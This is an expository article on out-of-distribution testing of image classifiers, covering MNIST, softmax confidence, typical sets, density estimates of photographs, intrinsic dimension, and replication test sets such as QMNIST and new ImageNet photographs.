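# Sampling realistic images and testing image classifiers on out-of-distribution inputs

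## Images, data distributions and classifiers

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable parameters. Engineers set the parameters using a collection of labelled images, the training set, and then measure how often the network gives the right label on a second collection, the test set, which normally comes from the same source. However, the classifier accepts any grid of pixels of the right size, and only a minute share of those grids resemble anything in either set. Out-of-distribution testing is the study of what a classifier does with inputs from other sources, such as photographs from an unfamiliar camera or pictures of objects that are not on its list of labels. In related work on sampling, researchers fit a model to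 a collection of images so that it can produce new ones that people would take for members of the collection. Evaluators can use these images as additional test inputs, and some of the same models can also estimate how unusual an input is.

### Images as points

The usual small example is MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. *THE MNIST DATABASE* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges) describes 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each with a label from 0 to 9. Each image is a grid of 28 rows and 28 columns, and each pixel has a whole-number value from 0 (white background) to 255 (black ink). Reading the grid row by row gives a list of 784 numbers, which is a point in a 784-dimensional space called pixel space. This space contains all 256⁷⁸⁴ possible grey images of that size, whether or not they show a digit. Researchers often divide the values by 255 so that all the points lie in a cube with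 sides of length 1.

Distance in pixel space is only a rough guide to what an image shows. If a thin 1 moves three pixels to the right, the new image shares almost no ink with the original, so the two lie far apart. The results that LeCun and his co-authors list give some idea of how much relying on this distance reduces accuracy. Classifiers that find the nearest training images by straight-line distance and copy their labels make errors on 3% to 5% of the test digits. LeNet-5, an early convolutional neural network that scans an image for local patterns, makes errors on 0.95%.

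MNIST draws on two collections of handwritten digits held by NIST, the American standards institute. Census Bureau employees had written one and high-school students the other, and the employees' digits were much cleaner. LeCun and colleagues took half of the training set and half of the test set from each collection, with no writer appearing in both sets. They shrank each digit to fit a 20 by 20 box, which introduced the grey levels, and placed its centre of mass at the centre of the larger grid. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, later traced the digits back to their writers. They found that students wrote the first 5,001 test images and only 48 Census employees wrote the other 4,999, the reverse of the order given on MNIST's own page. They also found a rounding error that leaves the average digit half a pixel off centre. Classifiers trained on MNIST learn this offset too, since a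 network trained on correctly centred digits does substantially worse on the standard test set.

### From pixels to probabilities

A neural network classifier works in stages, which Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, write as a chain of functions. The first and largest part of the network turns the pixels into features, a list of numbers that respond to properties such as strokes and loops. A final layer computes one weighted sum of the features for each class. These sums are the logits, z₀ to z₉ for the ten digits, and they can take any value. The softmax function then converts them to probabilities:

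p(k | x) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here x is the image, k is a class and the sum is over all classes. The predicted label is the class with the largest probability, and that probability is the softmax confidence.

The probabilities sum to one for any input, whether a neat 7, a blank page or a photograph of a shoe, because the formula divides each exponential by the sum of all of them. Suppose the logit for 7 is 5 and the other nine logits are 0. Then the probability of a 7 is 148.4/157.4, or about 94%. If every logit drops by 100, the probabilities are unchanged, because the common factor cancels. The softmax therefore keeps the differences between logits but discards their overall level, which might have shown that the image matched no class well.

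Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, point out that for this loss the softmax is the right way to turn network outputs into an estimate of P(Y = k | x), the probability of each label given the image. The estimate assumes that some label on the list is correct, which *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) calls the closed-world assumption. *Open Set Wireless Standard Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), a paper on recognising radio signals, likewise says that forcing the values to sum to one is reasonable only if the classes cover every case. Its alternative is the sigmoid function, which maps each logit separately into the range from 0 to 1,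 so that all the values can be low at once.

The formula allows a classifier to give an unfamiliar image nearly equal probabilities, about 10% for each digit. But in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) found that the networks of the time gave nearly equal probabilities for only a small fraction of inputs from unknown classes. Li and colleagues give a reason to expect this result. Training rewards features that separate the listed classes from each other, but gives the network no incentive to learn features that separate those classes from everything else. A network that distinguishes 7s from 1s by the bar at the top could therefore classify a capital T as a 7 with high confidence.

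### The data distribution and what test accuracy estimates

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual definition of "images like those in the training set", which are images drawn from a joint probability distribution P(X, Y) over images X and labels Y. This distribution factors into P(X), how probable each image is, and P(Y | X), how probable each label is for that image. For MNIST, one can picture drawing from it as choosing a writer from one of the two groups, collecting a digit, and then scanning, shrinking and centring it. The standard assumption is that training and test images are independent draws from the same distribution. This is an idealisation, because MNIST is a finite set of files and many different distributions could have produced it.

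The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) separates true risk from empirical risk. True risk is the average loss over the whole distribution, which nobody can compute because the distribution is unknown. Empirical risk is the average loss over the examples at hand. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, empirical risk on the test set is the test error rate, and true risk is the chance of an error on a fresh draw. The test error estimates that chance, with an uncertainty that depends on the number of test images. For an error rate ν on n independent images, Yadav and Bottou use the 95% interval

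ν ± 2√(ν(1 − ν)/n)

so that 100 errors on 10,000 digits mean an error rate of 1% plus or minus 0.2 percentage points. They note that the interval strictly holds for a single use of the test set, whereas researchers have used MNIST's for decades. The independence assumption is shaky too, given that 48 people wrote almost half of the test digits, although those digits are so clean that they contribute few of the errors.

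A larger limitation of test accuracy is that it weights each image by its probability under the data distribution, so images with practically no probability have practically no effect on it. Hein and colleagues reason that a generator of uniformly random pixels has zero or nearly zero chance of producing a handwritten digit. The distribution of MNIST images is just as unlikely to produce static, so changing a classifier's answers on all images of static would not change its accuracy on MNIST.

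### A blurred 7, a letter B and static

An image is in-distribution if it comes from the data distribution and out-of-distribution if it comes from some other one. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for methods that detect unfamiliar inputs, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) note that earlier work had not defined the term mathematically. They call a second distribution out-of-distribution relative to a first if some regions hold nearly all of the second's probability and a vanishing amount of the first's. Car pictures meet this condition relative to a set of labelled animal pictures. The definition applies to distributions, so an odd-looking image does not by itself show that the source has changed. For example, a very sloppy 4 by one of the high-school students who wrote digits for MNIST still comes from the MNIST distribution.

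Distributions can differ in more than one way. In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not. A blurred 7 is an example, because MNIST contains few or no images with that much blur, but people still read the image as a 7. A letter B is an example of semantic shift, because none of the ten labels is correct for it. Television static has no correct label either, and it also differs from the digits in its texture and its spread of grey levels.

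*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) includes a set of tests for MNIST classifiers. The covariate-shifted images are 9,298 digits from USPS, a set taken from American mail, and 26,032 from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The images with semantic shift but a similar visual style come from notMNIST, which contains letters, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing. Another group differs in both content and style, and contains textures, scenes and colour photographs of objects. The first version of the *OpenOOD* benchmark (2022) likewise calls datasets with only semantic shift near-OOD, and those that also have an obvious change of style far-OOD, which would include static.

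Formal definitions of semantic shift differ somewhat. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) defines it as a change in P(Y | X) with P(X) fixed, the reverse of covariate shift. The 2021 survey by Yang and colleagues defines it as a change in P(Y), the mix of classes, which naturally changes P(X) too. The survey's definition fits the letter B better, because that shape is rare among digits and so the images themselves have changed. The first definition fits a handwritten letter O whose pixels could have come from an MNIST zero. Only the intended label differs, so no method that uses only the pixels could detect the shift.

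Researchers use the term "out-of-distribution" even more loosely. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry dog as in-distribution because "dog" is on the list of labels, but a sufficiently blurry dog would be out-of-distribution under their own formal definition. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, warn that this ambiguity can lead people to mistake progress in limited cases for general progress. They propose four categories: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. It is safer to name the other distribution every time.

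The terminology reflects a practical dispute over whether a system should reject a blurred 7 or read it. The 2022 paper by Yang and colleagues argues for reading it, on the grounds that generalising beyond the training images is the main aim of machine learning. The 2021 survey allows exceptions for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a system may need to reject any input that differs from its training data.

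### Density, mass and the typical set

It is tempting to say that familiar images are the ones with high probability under P(X). In a space with hundreds of dimensions this needs care, because "probability" can mean two different things. Density is probability per unit of volume at a point. Probability mass is density added up over a region, and it determines where draws actually fall. (Density even depends on the units: recording pixels on a scale of 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides every density by 255⁷⁸⁴ and leaves every mass unchanged.)

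A standard Gaussian distribution shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that a generator fills each of 784 pixels with an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, where 0 stands for mid-grey. The density of an image x is

p(x) = (2π)⁻³⁹² exp(−‖x‖²/2)

where ‖x‖ is the distance from x to the origin. The density is highest at the origin, which is the uniform grey image, and falls in every direction from there.

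The squared distance of a draw from the origin is the sum of its 784 squared pixel values. Each averages 1, so the sum averages 784, with a standard deviation of about 40. The distance therefore stays close to √784 = 28, and about 95% of draws lie between 26.6 and 29.4. At distance 28 the exponent in the formula is −392, so the density at the origin is e³⁹² (about 10¹⁷⁰) times that of a typical draw. Even so, the generator will never in practice produce an image near the origin, which would be almost uniformly grey.

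Draws from a 784-dimensional standard Gaussian almost always land about 28 from the origin, even though the density is highest at the origin, because there is far more volume at that distance. A ball of radius 28 has 2⁷⁸⁴ (about 10²³⁶) times the volume of a ball of radius 14, which far outweighs the higher density near the origin. The chance that a draw lands within 14 of the origin is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The probability mass at distance r is proportional to r⁷⁸³ exp(−r²/2), where the first factor comes from the growing volume and the second from the falling density. The product peaks sharply near 28. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) cites the general result, the Gaussian annulus theorem, that most of the mass in D dimensions lies near radius √D.

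The thin shell around radius 28 is the typical set of this distribution. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, give the formal definition from information theory. The entropy H of a distribution is the average of −log p(x) over its draws. A single image is typical, to within a tolerance ε, if

H − ε ≤ −log p(x) ≤ H + ε

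For the Gaussian above, this simplifies to ½|784 − ‖x‖²| ≤ ε. Setting ε = 40 includes roughly 95% of draws. The grey image is excluded because its density is too high, which makes the left side 392.

The original definition of the typical set concerns long sequences of independent draws, for which a theorem guarantees that nearly all the probability falls in that set. *SCOPED* (2025) applies the definition to single inputs in high dimensions and concludes that in-distribution data should lie in the typical set, while a point of very high density may lie outside it. This holds for the Gaussian, because its 784 independent pixels act as a long sequence, but pixels in real images depend heavily on one another. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) caution that they know of concentration results only for special families of distributions,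 which exclude many that arise in practice. The Gaussian shows that the point of highest density can be far from typical, but how closely photographs or digits follow the same pattern is an empirical question.

### Two questions for an evaluator

Typicality depends on P(X) alone, while softmax probabilities estimate P(Y | X) on the assumption that some listed label is right. Someone deciding whether to rely on a classifier needs to know about both. Zhang and colleagues describe the ideal system as one that can identify whether an image's true label is on the list and, if it is, assign that label accurately. MNIST's test set measures how accurately a classifier labels ordinary digits, and blurred 7s extend that test to digits of unfamiliar appearance. Letters and static test whether the classifier can identify images that have no correct label on the list. A classifier could label all 10,000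 test digits correctly and still fail on every image of a letter or static.

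## How much of the space of possible images looks real

Researchers can estimate how many realistic images there are using generative models, many of which give a probability q(x) for any image x. The usual measure of fit is the average negative log-likelihood, the mean of −log q(x) over test images. It is in bits if the logarithm has base 2 and in nats (about 1.44 bits each) if the logarithm is natural.

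If a distribution q spreads its probability evenly over N images and gives all others zero, each of the N images has probability 1/N. Then −log₂ q(x) equals log₂ N for every draw, so an average of b bits corresponds to 2ᵇ images.

### Counting black-and-white digits

The standard benchmark for this measure is a version of MNIST in which every pixel is black or white. Researchers make it by treating each grey value as a probability, so a 60% grey pixel becomes black with probability 0.6. Each image has 784 pixels, so there are 2⁷⁸⁴ (about 10²³⁶) possible images, and a model that gave each pixel an even chance of being black would need 784 bits per image. *PixelVAE* (2016), which combines a short list of random numbers with a network that predicts each pixel from earlier ones, needs about 79 nats, or 114 bits. That suggests roughly 2¹¹⁴ (2 × 10³⁴) typical images. The chance that a random image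 is one of them is 2¹¹⁴/2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻²⁰².

This estimate treats the model's average as if it were the entropy of the digits. What the test set actually estimates is the cross-entropy between the data distribution p and the model q, which is

−Σ p(x) log q(x) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

where H(p) is the entropy of the data and KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model fits. The divergence is never negative, so the cross-entropy is an upper bound on the entropy, and a better model can only bring the count down. (Many models add a second margin, because they can compute only an upper bound on their own negative log-likelihood.)

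Better models have lowered the figure only slightly. Maaløe, Fraccaro and colleagues (2019), in *BIVA*, reached at most 78.59 nats on the same fixed set of black-and-white digits. Later work mostly uses a variant that redraws the black and white pixels for every training batch. According to *Bayesian Flow Networks* (2023), results on the two are not comparable, because redrawing in effect enlarges the training set. The lowest figure it lists for the variant is 76.93 nats, or 111 bits, from a model trained with altered copies of the digits. A more recent model, *ShortListing Model* (2025), reached 82.16 nats when generating in 100 steps. Lowering the figure from 114 bits to 111 divides the count by eight, which hardly matters beside a factor of 10²⁰². Even if the true entropy were half of 114 bits, the chance would be near 10⁻²¹⁹ and the conclusion would be the same.

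The assumption that all the images are equally likely matters more. Suppose that half of all draws come evenly from 2¹⁰⁰ neat digits and the other half from 2¹²⁸ messy ones. The entropy is then 115 bits, which suggests 2¹¹⁵ images, but there are about 8,000 times that many messy digits alone. The count is accurate only when nearly all draws have similar probabilities, as they do in the typical set of a long sequence of independent draws. It also depends on what the data distribution produces rather than what people would accept, so it leaves out legible digits in styles that no writer in the collection used and includes many copies of the same pen strokes that differ only in their grey edge pixels.

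The count also depends on the number of grey levels. *Variational Polya Tree* (2025) reports 0.94 bits per pixel on MNIST. If that figure refers to images with 256 levels, each image takes 737 bits, which implies about 10²²² digit images out of 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible grids. There are far more grey digits than black-and-white ones, presumably because each set of strokes can be shaded in many slightly different ways. But the number of possible grids grows faster, so a random grey grid has only about a 10⁻¹⁶⁶⁶ chance of being one of the digits.

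### Measuring the density of photographs

Photographs vary much more than digits, and measuring their density takes a more complex method. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained a network on ImageNet64, a large collection of photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The network takes an image y and a noise variance t and returns an energy U(y, t), the negative log density of y among images with that much noise. Setting t to zero gives the negative log density of a clean image.

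To train it, they add Gaussian noise of variance t to a photograph x with d pixel values, which gives a noisy image y. The correct energy satisfies two equations, in which E[· | y] is the average over all the clean images that could have produced y:

∇U(y, t) = E[(y − x)/t | y]

∂U/∂t = E[d/(2t) − ‖y − x‖²/(2t²) | y]

The gradient ∇U with respect to the image is the negative of the score function, and a model learns it by learning to remove noise, as diffusion models do. However, the gradient only describes how density changes between neighbouring images, so if two groups of images lie far apart with no data between them, the gradient near each group doesn't determine their relative densities. The derivative with respect to t makes it possible to compare them. Separate groups blur and merge as the noise grows, so one can track the change in energy from one group up to a high noise level and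 back down to the other. At the highest noise level the images are practically pure Gaussian noise, whose entropy has a known formula, and this fixes the overall constant.

Guth and colleagues checked the method on a mixture of two Gaussians in 1,000 dimensions, where they knew the true density. Training on both equations recovered that density, but training on the gradient alone did not. The trained network computes the densities of 50,000 photographs in 12 seconds, while an ordinary diffusion network takes more than three hours.

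For photographs there is no true density to compare with, so they tested whether the density estimates depend on the choice of training images. They trained two networks on images from separate halves of the collection and compared the densities that the networks gave to the same photographs. The networks disagreed widely when trained on 100 images each but gave nearly identical values when trained on 100,000 each, although images of high density needed more data before the networks agreed. This rules out large random errors, but two networks of the same design could still share a systematic one. The average negative log-likelihood on test photographs was 3.36 bits per colour value, which offers some reassurance because the other models in their comparison range from 2.99 to 3.81. Differences in image preparation alone can shift such figures by half a bit.

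For the count, they used a network trained on greyscale versions of the photographs. Its average log density implies that natural images fill a fraction of about 10⁻¹·¹⁴ᵈ of the cube of possible images, where d is now 4,096, the number of pixels. With 256 grey levels, this gives an entropy of 4.20 bits per pixel, or about 10⁵¹⁸⁰ realistic images out of 10⁹⁸⁶⁰ possible ones. A random grid therefore has about a 10⁻⁴⁶⁸⁰ chance of being one of them. Converting the density to a count assumes that the density barely changes within a single grey level.

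### Static, plain grey and everything between

Guth and colleagues give log densities in decibels per dimension, (10/d) log₁₀ p(x). On this scale, a uniform distribution over the whole cube is at 0, and each extra 10 decibels multiplies the density by 10⁴⁰⁹⁶. The average photograph is at 11.4. The 50,000 test photographs range from about 2.5 to 37, so the highest density is about 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ times the lowest. Photographs with high density show a small object on a blank, often white background, while those with low density are full of fine texture.

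Such improbable photographs turn up in a set of 50,000 because there are vastly more ways to arrange dense foliage than to place a small object on a white background. The larger number of possible foliage images almost exactly makes up for their lower probability density.

The spread also shows that photographs do not behave like the Gaussian example. In a standard Gaussian with 4,096 dimensions, the log density of draws has a standard deviation of about 0.05 decibels per dimension, compared with about 4 for the curve that Guth and colleagues fitted to the photographs. Photographs are therefore far from equally likely, and the figure of 10⁵¹⁸⁰ is a kind of average rather than the total number of photographs. If one photograph in 50,000 has a density as low as 2.5 decibels per dimension, there must be around 10⁸⁸⁰⁰ such images. Counting them all would raise a random grid's chance of looking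 like some photograph to roughly 10⁻¹⁰³⁰, still far too small to matter in practice.

Uniform random noise is at the bottom of the scale, at about −1.4, below every test photograph. Since nearly all of the cube is noise, this density means that a draw from the distribution of photographs would look like static about once in 10⁵⁷⁰ tries. A plain mid-grey image is at the opposite end, at about 47.5, well above the densest photograph in the test set, much like the origin in the Gaussian example. Both values need some caution because, as Guth and colleagues note, nothing in the training controls the energy away from the data.

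### The manifold hypothesis and intrinsic dimension

The most common account of how realistic images are arranged is the manifold hypothesis. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) states it as the assumption that data in a high-dimensional space lie on or near a manifold, a smooth surface with fewer dimensions. For example, a handwritten 1 varies in slant, length, thickness and a few other ways, so a short list of numbers might describe it almost as well as 784 pixel values. The length of the shortest such list is the intrinsic dimension.

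Many estimators infer the dimension from distances between neighbouring images. On a flat d-dimensional surface with evenly spread points, the number of points within distance r of a given point grows as rᵈ. If r₁ is the distance to the 10th nearest neighbour and r₂ the distance to the 20th, the number of points has doubled, so

d = log 2 / (log r₂ − log r₁)

If the 20th neighbour is 7% farther away than the 10th, the estimated dimension is about 10. Levina and Bickel's more common version averages the logarithms of such ratios over the k nearest neighbours and takes the reciprocal. Local principal component analysis instead finds the directions in which a group of neighbours spreads out and counts those that account for a substantial share of the variance.

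For MNIST these methods and newer ones disagree by a factor of almost ten. Pottier, Lesueur and Thorin (2026), in *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction*, write that published estimates typically fall between 10 and 15. Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, obtained much higher values, which differ from digit to digit:

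| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated dimension | 102 | 66 | 120 | 109 | 73 | 101 | 109 | 72 | 114 | 104 |

Kiani and colleagues used a diffusion model to generate many samples close to a given digit and collected the score vector at each one. Near a manifold, these vectors point back towards it, so they span the directions that lead off it. Subtracting the number of those directions from 784 gives the manifold's dimension.

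Sample size probably explains much of the disagreement. MNIST has about 6,000 training images per digit. If these were spread evenly through a 100-dimensional ball, the nearest neighbour of the central image would be about 92% of the way to the edge, and halving that distance would take 2¹⁰⁰ times as many images. An estimator that relies on real neighbours can therefore examine only large regions, where the surface may curve a lot. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux tested eight estimators on 1,000 points from spheres of 2 to 20 dimensions, and five underestimated the dimension by more as it rose. A diffusion model can generate samples arbitrarily close together, so it can pick up slight variations that distant neighbours obscure, such as a small wobble in the edge of a stroke.

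The higher figures also have weaknesses. They depend on the diffusion model having learned the right score, and on a judgement about which directions are large enough to count. Real images also contain noise, and Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux found that noise raised the estimates from all eight estimators. For example, an edge pixel whose grey level varies at random adds a direction to the data that is unrelated to how people write.

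The count of black-and-white digits does not determine how many coordinates are needed to describe a digit, because 114 bits can specify 12 coordinates to about one part in 700 each, or 100 coordinates to little more than one bit each. Plausibly, a dozen or so numbers describe the main differences between digits, and many more describe the small ones.

### Several manifolds, and dimensions that change with scale

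The variation between digits in the table is a problem for the simplest form of the hypothesis, because a single manifold has the same dimension everywhere. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, Caterini and colleagues, 2022) argues that it is unrealistic to expect 1s and 8s to need the same number of coordinates. It proposes that images lie on a union of separate manifolds with different dimensions, which roughly correspond to the classes. One can gradually deform any 2 into any other 2 through images that are all 2s, but a path from a 2 to an 8 probably passes through shapes that are neither.

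To test whether the pieces are separate, they used generative models that turn a random latent vector into an image through a continuous function. A continuous function maps a connected space to a connected set, so a single model that covers several separate pieces must also produce some images in the gaps between them. They compared one model for the whole dataset with a set of models, one per class, that together used the same amount of computation. They measured the Fréchet inception distance between generated and real images, which is lower for a closer match. On MNIST, the distance was 19.1 for the single model and 13.5 for the per-class models. Separate models trained on random groups of digits did worse than either, at 23.7, so the improvement did not come merely from having more models.

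The same pattern held for Fashion-MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The results for SVHN, the photographed house numbers, are less convincing because random groups did slightly better than groups based on the digits. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, splitting by class made the results much worse. Brown and colleagues suspect this is because each class has too few images.

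Brown and colleagues then applied the Levina–Bickel estimator to each class separately. The estimates varied widely between classes in every dataset except SVHN, and the variation persisted when they changed the number of neighbours. They also found that classes of higher dimension are harder to classify, and that giving those classes more weight in the training loss improved accuracy.

Guth and colleagues found that lowering the contrast of a photograph raises its density, so a path of high density joins any two photographs. The path fades one photograph to plain grey and then brings up the other. Its middle has high density but almost no probability mass, so a collection of photographs would contain practically no examples of it. The set of realistic images counts as separate pieces if that requires only an absence of images between them, but not if it requires low density.

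The same work suggests that even a fixed dimension for each class is too simple. Guth and colleagues define the effective dimension around an image x, at noise variance t, as

d_eff(x, t) = (1/t) E‖x − x̂(y)‖²

where y is x with noise added and x̂(y) is the best possible estimate of the clean image given y. If the images near x lie on a flat surface, the estimate removes the noise that points off the surface but cannot remove the noise along it, because moving along the surface leads to other realistic images. The remaining error is t for each dimension of the surface, so dividing by t gives the number of dimensions.

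In the 64 by 64 photographs, the number of dimensions depends strongly on both the image and the amount of noise. For noise variances between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻², with pixel values from 0 to 1, it covers almost the whole range from 0 to 4,096. An object on a blank background has a low dimension even when the noise is small. A photograph full of texture has nearly all 4,096 dimensions even when the noise is fairly large, so almost any small change to its pixels gives another plausible texture. Below a variance of about 10⁻⁵ the figures mean less, because the noise is smaller than a single grey level. Guth and colleagues add that the dimensions they found are still too high to explain how networks learn the distribution from so few images, and they suspect that natural images have further, undescribed regularities.

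## Testing on fresh and altered real images

The simplest further test of a classifier uses new real images with correct labels. Evaluators can collect fresh images from the source of the training set, or alter existing test images in ways that keep their labels correct. Neither method requires a generative model, but the number of images limits what evaluators can conclude from either.

### What 10,000 test digits can show

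Suppose a classifier labels 99.7% of MNIST's 10,000 test digits correctly, making 30 errors. The standard error, the square-root term in the 95% interval given earlier, is √(0.003 × 0.997 / 10,000), or about 0.055 percentage points. The interval for the accuracy runs from about 99.59% to 99.81%, so another classifier that scores 99.75% may be no better.

Comparing two classifiers on the same digits is more sensitive, because the digits that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Yadav and Bottou count the digits that only the first classifier gets wrong, n₁₂, and those that only the second gets wrong, n₂₁. The first is worse, with 95% confidence, if

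n₁₂ − n₂₁ ≥ 1.7 √(n₁₂ + n₂₁)

An accuracy difference of only 0.04 points is enough if the second classifier corrects four of the first one's errors and makes no new ones.

The standard error is no help for a classifier that makes no errors at all, because the formula then gives zero. If the true error rate is b, the chance of getting n independent images right is (1 − b)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for b gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n. A perfect score on 10,000 digits is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to 0.03%. To show that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million digits without an error, or about 4.7 million with one error. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, use the exact limit for any number of errors e, which is the value of b that solves

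Σⱼ₌₀ᵉ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j images from n, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is too low.

All of this assumes independent draws. Three million digits written by a thousand people would be weaker evidence than three million each written by a different person, because someone who writes 4s oddly will cause the same error repeatedly.

### The lost MNIST digits

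The makers of MNIST prepared 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. Yadav and Bottou rebuilt them in 2019 and called the result QMNIST. They started from two paragraphs in a 1994 paper on how the NIST originals were cropped, shrunk and centred. They wrote a program to do the same, paired each of its outputs with the closest MNIST training digit, and studied the worst matches to find the steps they had got wrong. In the final version, no pixel of a training digit differs from MNIST by more than 3 of the 255 grey levels, except in 147 digits that are shifted by one pixel. They tuned the program on training digits only, then used it to produce the missing test digits.

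Researchers had been reporting results on the same 10,000 digits for 25 years, and some of their progress might have come from choosing methods that happened to suit those digits. The recovered digits made it possible to check:

| Classifier | Error on the 10,000 standard digits | Error on the 50,000 recovered digits |
|---|---|---|
| Three nearest training images | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61% | 2.02% |
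| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Three convolutional networks combined | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Every error rate rose, but the classifiers' ranking hardly changed. Only ResNet-18 and VGG-11, two standard convolutional networks, swapped places, and the difference between them is within the margin of error. Yadav and Bottou conclude that overuse has damaged the test set far less than people feared. Some of the rise may instead have occurred because the standard 10,000 digits are a little easier than the rest. The nearest-neighbour method has hardly any settings to tune, yet its error rate rose by almost as much as LeNet-5's.

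They attribute the stable order to the sensitivity of paired comparisons. For example, one classifier might have an error rate of 2.0% and another 1.7%, with the first making 40 errors that the second avoids and the second making 10 that the first avoids. Even if this were one of 4,545 such comparisons on the same digits, one could still conclude with 95% confidence that the first classifier is worse. By contrast, after only 50 experiments, the confidence interval around the first classifier's own error rate widens to 2% plus or minus 0.5 points.

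### New photographs for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The main photograph benchmarks had no hidden test images, so Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the original collection procedures. For CIFAR-10, they returned to the larger collection it was drawn from and matched the mix of search keywords within each class. Two of the researchers selected 2,000 images by following the original labelling instructions. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they took photographs from Flickr with upload dates similar to the originals. At least ten paid online workers judged whether each photograph showed its intended class, and the share who said it did is the image's selection frequency. Recht and colleagues also measured this frequency for some of the original images, then chose 10,000 new ones with a matching spread of frequencies.

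Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model went from 98.4% to 95.5%, and the best ImageNet model from 82.9% to 72.2%. Straight lines describe the results well, with accuracies in per cent:

CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

Sampling error is too small to explain drops of this size. Recht and colleagues considered two other causes. An "adaptivity gap" arises if researchers have tuned their models to the particular images in the old test set, and a "distribution gap" arises if the new images come from a slightly different distribution. The most accurate models generally lost the least, which is why both slopes are above 1. If tuning were the main cause, the newest models should have lost the most, since they build on the longest history of tuning.

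A simple model shows how harder images could produce this pattern without any overuse. Suppose that image difficulty follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and that a classifier with skill s gets an image of difficulty τ right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative standard Gaussian distribution. Its accuracy is then

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

A harder test set has a higher μ, which lowers the number inside Φ by the same amount for every classifier. If that number falls by 0.4, a classifier with 98% accuracy drops to 95% and one with 90% drops to 81%. The weaker classifier loses more because more of its correct answers were borderline. Recht and colleagues offer the model as an illustration rather than as the true explanation.

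They also showed how much the choice of images matters by building two more ImageNet test sets from the same candidates:

| New ImageNet test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

They checked all three sets by hand for wrong labels, so the differences come from how easily people recognise the object. But the original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so the matched set should have been about as easy as the originals.

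Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found the likely reason. With only about ten workers per image, the measured frequency is noisy. Flickr candidates are also less clear on average than ImageNet images, which an earlier round of workers had already filtered. A candidate that scores 75% is therefore more likely than an ImageNet image with the same score to be a poor image with a lucky result. They compare choosing candidates by score to flipping a pile of fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The kept coins match two-headed coins on those ten flips, but would land tails about half the time if flipped again.

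When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers look at each image, the average frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the matched set. Correcting for the bias left 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point drop unexplained. Most of the drop therefore came from an unintended change in the distribution.

Overuse could still explain some of the remainder. Recht and colleagues acknowledged that it might have inflated all scores by a similar amount, which would not change the slopes. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) expresses surprise that heavy reuse had done so little harm. It cites evidence from Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests, where rankings on public data closely predicted rankings on data the organisers kept private. However, inflating all scores equally would not change the rankings either.

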